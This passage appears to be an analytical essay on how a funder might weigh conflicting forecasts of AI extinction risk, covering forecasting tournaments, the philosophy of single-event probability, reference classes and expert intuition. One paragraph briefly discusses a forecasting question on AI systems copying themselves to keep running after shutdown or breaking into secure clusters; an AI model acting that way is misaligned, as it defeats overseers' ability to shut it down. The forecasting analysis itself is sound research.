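The ratio falls when the questions assume that powerful AI arrives and allow more time for the consequences. This suggests that the groups disagreed a good deal about when AI would become powerful, and somewhat less about what would happen then. However, the gap in percentage points doesn't shrink (it is 1.8 in the first row and 2 in the last), and percentage points determine how much a funder should expect to lose. The comparison is rough, because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered, and the questions in the last four rows covered extinction from any cause.

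### A second attempt with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute then held a more concentrated debate on AI alone, as an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The concerned group's median forecast was a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

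These figures are further apart than the XPT's because the institute chose people who disagreed. The definition was also broader, since it included an unrecoverable collapse, such as the population staying below a million for a million years.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. A crux was useful only if it would be settled by 2030. For each question, people estimated the probability of a yes and what they would think the long-run risk was if the answer was yes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page with the project's code and data, gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but she would still say 3% if it did, so the question is useless as a crux for her.

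If Eve had said she would go up to 10% after a yes, she would have to go down to about 1.8% after a no, because her current 3% must equal the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. A question is a good crux for two people who disagree if they expect the answer to bring their estimates closer together.

The participants found few questions like that. One of the best was expected to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. The institute's researchers concluded that misunderstanding and lack of effort were not the main reasons for the gap, and that different expectations for the years before 2030 explained little of it. They found more evidence that the groups disagreed about the longer run and about how the world works in general.

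One question was whether AI systems could keep themselves running by copying themselves. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the question's wording was ambiguous. It might require only that the remaining copies could replace one that somebody shut down, or it might require breaking into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. If participants interpreted the question in different ways, they could have given different forecasts without disagreeing about AI.

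Participants in the project spent weeks on one subject and still didn't converge, which weakens the complaint that the XPT failed only because people spread their attention over 59 questions. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes the study as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration. But the 22 participants were probably harder to persuade than most people, because the organisers picked them for their disagreement, so a funder's own advisers might converge more.

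The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. As in the XPT survey, people with very different views of this century agreed more about longer periods. But a funder's decision about a pause this year depends on forecasts for nearer dates, where the groups disagree most.

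### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

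The typical participant, though, did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The organisers explain that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. Similarly, simple extrapolation beat the experts in Tetlock's first project. A funder with a reliable trend to extend might therefore not have needed a panel.

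The simple rules were better suited to these questions than they would be to many questions about AI strategy. A rule that assumes no change would have been badly wrong about AI benchmarks, and there is no trend to extend when predicting whether governments will sign a pause treaty.

The worst surprises were about AI. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

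| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, but both overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 600,000, but the true figure was about 10,000.

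The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were closer to the outcomes on AI but further off on climate technology. The experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may just tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress a lot. If the second explanation is right, we would expect the two groups to have similar overall accuracy, as they did.

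### Four misses with one cause

If the four AI outcomes were independent, they would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did. The experts gave each outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI better would now have reason to favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

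That calculation is wrong because the outcomes largely share a cause. Companies trained larger language models on more data and found better ways to train them, which improved the models' mathematics, general knowledge and reading together. A forecaster who had expected progress to stall in 2022 would therefore miss on all four questions, while one who had expected it to continue would do fairly well on all of them. Using a single pair of typical probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, gives a ratio of only 2.5.

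The earlier formula for correlated errors similarly implies that the four questions would be worth about 1.2 independent observations if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. That correlation is only illustrative, and the Olympiad result probably adds more than the others because it required long proofs instead of short or multiple-choice answers. But the true number of independent observations is likely to be much closer to one than to four.

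In the XPT, superforecasters with excellent records underestimated the pace of AI over less than three years. The experts also underestimated it, but by less. This gives the funder some reason to expect danger sooner than the superforecasters did, which matters if the pause campaign's value depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. The funder has much less reason to adopt the experts' 3% probability of extinction from AI, because someone can predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

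### Whose forecast for 2100 to trust

The median improved on individual forecasts across 38 XPT questions about several subjects, which a supporter of ensembles could take as a reason for the funder to use the median for 2100 as well. The funder would still have to decide whose median to use. A simple pool of the 89 superforecasters and 32 AI experts would give the superforecasters nearly three quarters of the votes, only because the organisers recruited more of them. If the funder gave the groups equal weight, the plain mean of 0.38% and 3% would be 1.7% and the logarithmic pool about 1.1%. The 38 settled questions don't show which of these methods is best.

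The forecasts on the Olympiad question also shared an error that averaging would not have removed. One group gave 2.3% and the other gave 8.6%, so any average of the two would have been below 9%. The forecasts for 2100 could share an error too, in either direction.

A sceptic could go further and say the tournament shows that accuracy is irrelevant to long-run judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view that the funder could adopt.

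This result is weaker than it sounds. With about 169 people, chance alone would often produce a correlation of 0.08 in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Scores on 38 questions also depend a lot on luck. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is hard to tell from zero in a group this size. The questions also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the scores may be a poor measure of who understands AI.

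The result does rule out a strong relationship, which the funder would have needed to pick a side based on the scores. Other records are no more decisive. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at about 25%. A takeover need not mean extinction, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it shows that very good forecasters can be much more worried than the median superforecaster in the XPT.

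So the experiment supports using an ensemble for questions like the 38 that resolved, but it gives the funder no tested way to choose or weight one for 2100. If the funder must use a number, it would be sensible to check whether 0.4% and 3% lead to the same decision. The disagreement matters only if they don't, and in that case averaging the two would hide that the decision depends on which group is right.

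### What 2030 could add

The next large set of XPT questions settles in 2030. It includes questions on US spending on computing research, the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the number of serious international health emergencies. These outcomes have more varied causes than four AI benchmarks do, so they should give more independent evidence. They will also extend the record from three years to eight and let researchers check whether people who forecast accurately over eight years have different views of 2100.

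One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, although it will partly repeat what the benchmarks had already shown. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought it unlikely, so five more years without AGI would hardly count against the experts.

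We will learn almost nothing from the forecasts of extinction by 2030. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by then was one in a million. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said one in a hundred will have a Brier score only about 0.0001 worse than one who gave the median.

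## Whether an unrepeatable event can be given a useful probability

A funder choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% assumes that extinction from AI has a probability that someone can estimate. Some philosophers and economists would deny this, because extinction can happen only once. Others accept that a single event can have a probability but doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction from AI well enough to act on it.

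### Frequencies and single events

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn defined probability as how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. The mathematician Richard von Mises later defended a stricter version, under which an insurer can say how likely 40-year-olds are to die within a year, but the figure has no meaning for one particular 40-year-old. A 5% chance that governments will sign a pause treaty by 2040 would also be meaningless on this view, because the years up to 2040 will happen only once.

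This would rule out most of the forecasts that researchers have scored in tournaments. Silvio Berlusconi could leave office only once in 2011, yet forecasters gave probabilities for it, and the best of them did very well on questions of that kind. The researchers could check calibration across many different events, so they didn't need any one event to repeat. A frequency theorist can accept that check, because a forecaster's 70% statements themselves form a long series.

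The funder could then read a panel's 5% as a claim about the panel: when its members say 5% on similar questions, the answer is yes about one time in twenty. But someone has to decide which questions are similar, and questions about next year's elections may not be.

### Knight and Keynes on what nobody can measure

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three situations. People can work out the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. They can estimate the chance that a warehouse will burn down by counting past fires. In the third, which he called an estimate, they have no valid basis for grouping cases. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Economists now call the first two "risk" and the third "Knightian uncertainty".

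Knight wanted to explain profit. As FEE, a foundation that promotes free-market economics, summarises his argument, a firm can insure against a measurable risk for a small fixed cost, so it can't earn a profit by bearing one. That leaves uncertainty as the source of profit. Knight expected people in the manufacturer's position to form a best estimate and often to judge how likely it was to be right. But they couldn't derive that judgment from counted cases, and no insurer would take on the uncertainty.

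John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. He held that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that it often has no number. He thought people sometimes couldn't even say which of two conclusions was more probable. In 1937 he wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about some matters, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time.

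People can have useful probabilities for some questions like those on Keynes's list, even if they can't calculate them from a theory or a table of past cases. The question of which countries will get nuclear weapons within 25 years would fit on that list, and Tetlock's forecasters did better on it than someone who knew the base rate. A treaty to pause AI by 2040 would also fit on the list.

### Odds that people reveal by choosing

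Frank Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, objected that he couldn't perceive the logical relations that Keynes described. Patrick Suppes wrote in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (2006) that almost no one today defends Keynes's kind of view about these relations, though many people still think that some uncertainties have no number. In 1926 Ramsey proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti soon reached a similar view independently, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome.

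Suppose a funder would pay at most $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if governments sign a pause treaty by 2040. The funder's probability of a treaty is then 5%. If the funder would also pay $97 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is no treaty by then, someone could sell it both tickets for $102. The funder would collect $100 whatever happened and lose $2. To avoid such losses, the two prices must add up to $100, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 100%. This argument doesn't require the event to be repeatable.

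The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction for this reason. In a passage reproduced by Mises Wire, he says that we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to everything. The funder's decision would then imply a probability even if the funder refused to state one. Suppose it values a treaty at $1 billion, thinks a $200,000 grant can do no harm, and still declines to make the grant. It has acted as if the grant had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of bringing the treaty about.

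One choice reveals very little, though. A funder who valued the treaty at $100 million and put the chance anywhere below 1 in 500 would also decline, and so would a funder who thought the chance was good but feared that the campaign would backfire. Ramsey knew that choices depend on both beliefs and values, and he separated the two by imagining a long series of choices, which a one-off decision doesn't provide.

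People's choices may also fail to match any set of odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they think more than 30 are black. Savage's followers would call this a mistake, but whether or not it is one, we can't infer a probability from these people's choices.

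Consistency is also easy to achieve. One person can put the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 90%, and neither will ever buy a pair of tickets that is certain to lose money. The betting argument therefore shows that the funder can have a probability for a unique event, but not that the probability will be useful. Its usefulness depends on how it relates to evidence about similar cases.

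### The reference class problem

Venn gave an example of how similar cases can mislead. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, belongs to both groups, and their base rates support opposite decisions about whether he should go. Figures for English people with consumption would help, but Smith also has an age, a job and a medical history, and a class defined by enough of these details would contain only him.

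The funder can be in the same position. The pause campaign might seem likely to do good when compared with one set of past campaigns, and likely to do harm when compared with another. The choice of reference class then determines whether the estimated effect is good or bad, as well as how large it is.

Philosophers have usually seen this as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every interpretation of probability that gives people any guidance. Followers of Keynes have to choose which evidence to relate to the conclusion. People who define probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome have to say which features belong to the set-up. Ramsey's followers can avoid the problem by requiring only that beliefs be consistent, but then they can't tell John Smith what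 to believe about Madeira. If they add a rule, such as "match your beliefs to known frequencies", they have to say which frequencies.

Hájek calls the versions that escape the problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide their actions. He suggests treating every probability as conditional on a description. Smith's chance of harm is 90% given that he is English and 10% or less given that he has consumption, and the two figures don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell Smith which to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, because people still need to know which objective facts should constrain their beliefs.

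The lack of a unique correct reference class doesn't by itself rule out a useful probability for AI, because John Smith and drivers who buy car insurance don't have one either. In practice, a probability's usefulness depends on how much it changes when someone picks a different reasonable class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) suggests that for car accidents it might change by 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

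Insurers can also check their figures against many outcomes, which a funder with one campaign can't do. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can test its figures for young drivers, for city drivers and for young drivers in cities, and correct any that are wrong.

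Geopolitical questions fall between car accidents and AI. Tetlock's example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is Grexit, the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the eurozone. Although Grexit looked unique because no country had ever left, Tetlock points out that a forecaster could count it among failed negotiations, or more narrowly among countries withdrawing from international agreements, or narrower still, among forced currency conversions.

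A narrower class contains cases more like the one being forecast, but fewer of them. If 40% of 200 negotiations had failed, the standard error of that base rate (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) would be about 3.5 percentage points. If 2 of 5 currency conversions had gone ahead, the base rate would also be 40%, but the standard error would be 22 points. A forecaster can start from several of these classes and compare them, which is close to what Karnofsky's cluster thinker does. This works well if the base rates are 20%, 30% and 40%, but much less well if they differ by a factor of a thousand.

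### Base rates for extinction from AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, before considering arguments specific to AI. This starting estimate, or prior, ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes.

He averaged the estimates within each class in two ways, giving more weight to the ones he found more plausible. The geometric mean here is a weighted version of the logarithmic pool, so very small estimates pull it down much further than they pull down the arithmetic mean. These are the averages for a fifty-year period:

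| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that die out after a more capable species appears | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI systems so far | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

(The 0.14% must be an error, since it is higher than the largest estimate that Freitas-Groff lists for that class, 0.104%. He describes the whole exercise as rough.)

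Combining all the classes gave 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.032% with the geometric mean. Changing the averaging method made little difference to the hurricane forecasts for Miami, but here it changes the answer more than a hundredfold. The funder therefore still has to make a judgment, even with an ensemble of reference classes.

Much of the variation arises inside the classes, because the same extinctions give different base rates depending on how humans are described. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so the base rate is 50% if the reference class is the arrival of humans. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Across the 450 or so species of primate, the average is 0.11%.

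For past inventions, he used a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet. If *n* inventions have seemed threatening and none has caused human extinction, the estimate for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

With 7 inventions this is 6.3%, and with 80 it is 0.6%, roughly the ends of his range for this class. So the estimate depends heavily on whether we count broad categories of invention or every invention separately. The record also couldn't have contained an extinction, because nobody would have survived to count the inventions.

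Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. People who think about what humans did to other animals will worry more than people who think about asteroids. He concludes that there is a non-speculative case for concern, but that most classes don't support a risk above 50%.

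That result is useful to someone who had assumed the risk must be either negligible or overwhelming, but it's less useful to the funder, because both of the funder's candidate figures, 0.38% and 3%, are well inside the range. The exercise also mostly concerns what happens once superhuman AI exists, so the funder would still need to estimate whether and when anyone will build it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

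Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI reliably enough for governments to use the number, though they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgment.

They think AI is so different from all past cases that extinct animals, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents provide no evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is too strong for the animals, since many arguments for worrying about AI are about what intelligent beings do to less intelligent ones, and should apply to humans and mammoths. But Freitas-Groff's range suggests that the animals provide little evidence.

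Narayanan and Kapoor use the risk from asteroids to show what a theory can do. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has anything comparable for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

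The remaining basis for a probability is judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates of extinction by 2100 from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. In their written rationales, forecasters speculated about what an AI might want and used hardly any quantitative models. A track record could still justify trusting someone who can't explain their reasons. But if an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it on the strength of that record. They also argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events, or wait until 2100 for the results. They accept that reciprocal scoring may help with the wait, but not with the other two problems.

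They also doubt that aggregation helps, since most forecasters might share the same biases. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Far more of the XPT's experts than of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, so this argument gives the funder more reason to discount the experts' 3% than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

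Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is weaker. They think a forecaster with only a vague estimate will report the high end of the range, because the log score heavily penalizes near-zero forecasts of events that happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The best report under any proper score is the mean, 0.37%, which is nearly four times the middle value. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that the median might be closer to what we mean by a true belief. But the mean doesn't exaggerate the risk, because across many events with this same uncertainty, 0.37% would happen. That is the figure the funder needs to calculate an expected loss.

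Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom has to explain why to them, and shouldn't rely on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Companies that benefit from openly released AI models, for example, could fairly ask for more than a forecaster's hunch before giving up those models. This argument would hold even if the forecasts were accurate, as long as nobody could show that they were.

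The legitimacy argument applies to the funder only indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may be helpful to private decision makers, and a foundation doesn't owe the public a justification for every grant as a government does for a law. But the pause campaign asks governments to restrict AI development, and those governments would have to give reasons. A funder who accepts the argument should ask whether the campaign can offer governments a case that doesn't depend on a probability estimate.

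### Replies

A product manager at Metaculus replied that people make claims about the future all the time, whether or not they use numbers, and that words are worse than numbers. Twenty-three NATO officers assigned widely different probabilities to the same phrases. Two people who both call a risk "very low" may disagree by a factor of a thousand without noticing.

The reply also gave an example of how numbers help people compare their thinking. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second sees an 80% chance of the attack and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. The numbers show that the attack would surprise the first person but not the second.

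The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of revising the estimate to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the current estimate, which is ten times the one in a million this person claims to believe. This supports the reply, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "extremely unlikely" and "somewhat more worried".

The other main example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts gave readers a single figure to follow when the news was contradictory. But this is one success, chosen afterwards, on a question that was settled within three months and had many earlier wars as precedents. It supports forecasting unusual events shortly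 before they happen, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute. They accept governments using forecasts of AI milestones, provided the milestones are meaningful.

Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection, that nobody can call the risk low if nobody can estimate it. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is itself a forecast, and its reference class is no clearer than those of the forecasts they criticise. They leave the argument for it to a later instalment.

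They answer part of this in advance. They admit that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, although they find those reasons less persuasive, and they set them aside because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a defensible rule about what governments may do, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk, so it can't show that restrictions are unnecessary. The rule also depends on what counts as the default. A citizen could say that the companies building the technology are imposing a risk on everybody else and should have to justify it.

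For the funder, the objection means that unreliable forecasts don't favour either option. If it rejects both the 0.38% and the 3%, it still has to decide about the grant, and declining is also a choice whose consequences it can't estimate. Some planning methods are designed to work without agreed probabilities.

### How many questions would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about rare events with a calculation. Suppose the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and two forecasters, F and G, know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect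 a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks.

The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from luck on questions unrelated to rare events, such as whether things they called 50% likely happened. If both answer the same questions, they give the same forecasts on 99% of them and get identical scores there, so the luck cancels and only the questions on which they disagree affect the comparison.

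To see how much this matters, take only events with true probabilities below 1%, and write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. If an event's true probability is *p*, F's expected advantage under the log score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over values of *p* from 0 to ε, this is about ε/4, or 0.0025 per question. The variance of the advantage is also about ε/4, so the standard deviation is 0.05. After *N* questions, F's total advantage is 0.0025*N* on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05√*N*. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which takes about 1,100 questions.

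If the events have probabilities of every size, only one in a hundred is below 1%, so F and G need to share about a hundred times as many questions. The same method gives these figures:

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

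These figures are based on a bell curve for F's total advantage, which is only roughly accurate when the result depends on a few rare events. An exact calculation raises the 1,100 questions to about 1,400, of which about seven would resolve yes.

Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, and an evaluator could pick out the useful ones without knowing the true probabilities, because they are the questions on which G said 1%. So the overestimation that Narayanan and Kapoor call undetectable would show up after one or two thousand well-chosen questions. That is more than the IARPA tournament had, but fewer than Peng and colleagues used to compare language models. Organisers would have to write many more questions about unlikely events than they have tended to. They have written fewer because a tournament is dull when nearly every answer is no.

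Someone who exaggerated more crudely would be easier to catch. If they gave 1% to each of a long list of independent events whose real chances were negligible, the 1% would look doubtful after 300 of the events had failed to happen, because the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the 1% were right. In general, the number of questions needed to show that a habitual estimate is too high is about 3 divided by the stated probability. That is roughly 100 for 3%, 800 for 0.38% and 3 million for one in a million, so this kind of record could never support the very lowest estimates.

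Real tests would need more questions than this, because F and G know the true probabilities, while actual forecasters make other mistakes that would partly hide a difference like the one between F and G. Rare events can also share a cause, such as a financial crisis, which leaves fewer independent questions.

The calculation therefore shows that we can measure how forecasters handle small risks, but it doesn't answer the objection about reference classes. Even if we knew whether a forecaster exaggerates the chances of volcanic eruptions and bank failures, we might not know whether that forecaster is right about AI.

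How much the funder could learn depends on why people disagree. If the disagreement comes partly from a general attitude to catastrophe, as the XPT suggested, the funder could use a thousand questions about other unlikely disasters to find out who overrates or underrates them, then adjust the 3% or the 0.38%. If it comes from beliefs about what superhuman AI would do, the funder couldn't use those questions to adjust either figure.

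## Whether people can learn good judgment about AI strategy from experience

Where past cases conflict and nobody has a good theory, a funder has to rely on people's judgment. Some advisers have worked on AI policy for years and have a strong feeling about whether the pause campaign will do good. A cluster thinker also relies on such feelings to decide how much weight each perspective deserves. Psychologists have found that whether experience makes these feelings trustworthy depends heavily on the feedback people received.

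### Kind and wicked learning environments

In the early 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions. He was always right because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting the patients.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, use this story to explain "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In "kind" environments, feedback is accurate and plentiful. They compare the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. An environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically. A personnel manager, for instance, may know how well a test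 predicts job performance only among people who scored high enough to be hired.

More experience reduces random errors but may not reduce systematic ones. Another hundred patients would only have made the physician more confident. Wicked environments aren't necessarily hard to predict. The physician's forecasts were perfect, and Hogarth and colleagues point out that people may predict less accurately in a kind environment with a lot of noise than in some wicked ones.

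### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting flaws in intuitive judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions worked, such as fire commanders. They spent several years working through the disagreements they expected to have, and found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues indicate what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

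Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which were new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse trained on an adult ward might have misinterpreted them. The funder's advisers could make a similar mistake if their experience comes from campaigns about other subjects, since what worked for climate protests could do harm when the subject is AI.

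An adviser's confidence is a poor guide to whether the advice is right. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people very confident. An adviser who has heard the same argument from ten colleagues may feel certain about it.

Some professions meet the conditions better than others. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers mostly looked at behavioural fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists looked at static ones such as physics. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and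 intelligence analysts. He put nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups, because people can be expert at one part of a job and bad at another. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud.

AI strategy looks much more like the work of the second group. It depends on how people and governments behave, the subject keeps changing, and the same decision rarely comes up twice. But judgment in that group doesn't have to stay poor. In IARPA's tournament, volunteers answered the kind of question that intelligence analysts work on, and some were accurate year after year when questions were worded precisely and forecasts were scored promptly.

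Kahneman and Klein were also too pessimistic about long-range forecasting. Relying on Tetlock's first project, they called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", and asked readers to imagine the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But Tetlock's proliferation specialists had some skill even at 25 years. They can't have acquired it by making 25-year forecasts and waiting for the results, but they could learn much sooner what a country needs to build a bomb, and reason from that.

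The two conditions apply to intuition, so they don't rule out this kind of reasoning. An adviser could be right about a treaty in 2040 without having seen many treaties, but the funder should then ask what the adviser knows, and give little weight to a feeling the adviser can't explain.

### Feedback on strategic decisions

Delay is the most obvious problem with learning AI strategy from experience. Chess masters are thought to need about 10,000 hours of practice. If it takes ten years to see how a strategic decision turned out, someone with a 40-year career gets about four rounds of feedback. They can make several decisions at once, but those decisions will share the same political conditions. The lessons may also become outdated. An approach to lobbying that worked when few politicians had heard of AI might fail once AI becomes an election issue.

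Prompt feedback isn't always enough, because it may leave out what would have happened otherwise. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, describe a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. (The tools have changed a lot since then, so the trial says little about their value now.)

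Programmers usually find out quickly whether their code works, but they don't see how long the same task would have taken the other way. These programmers were wrong about whether their own daily work was going faster or slower, which is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of whether a campaign made governments more or less willing to sign a treaty. METR could correct the programmers because it ran a randomised trial, and nobody can do that with a single campaign.

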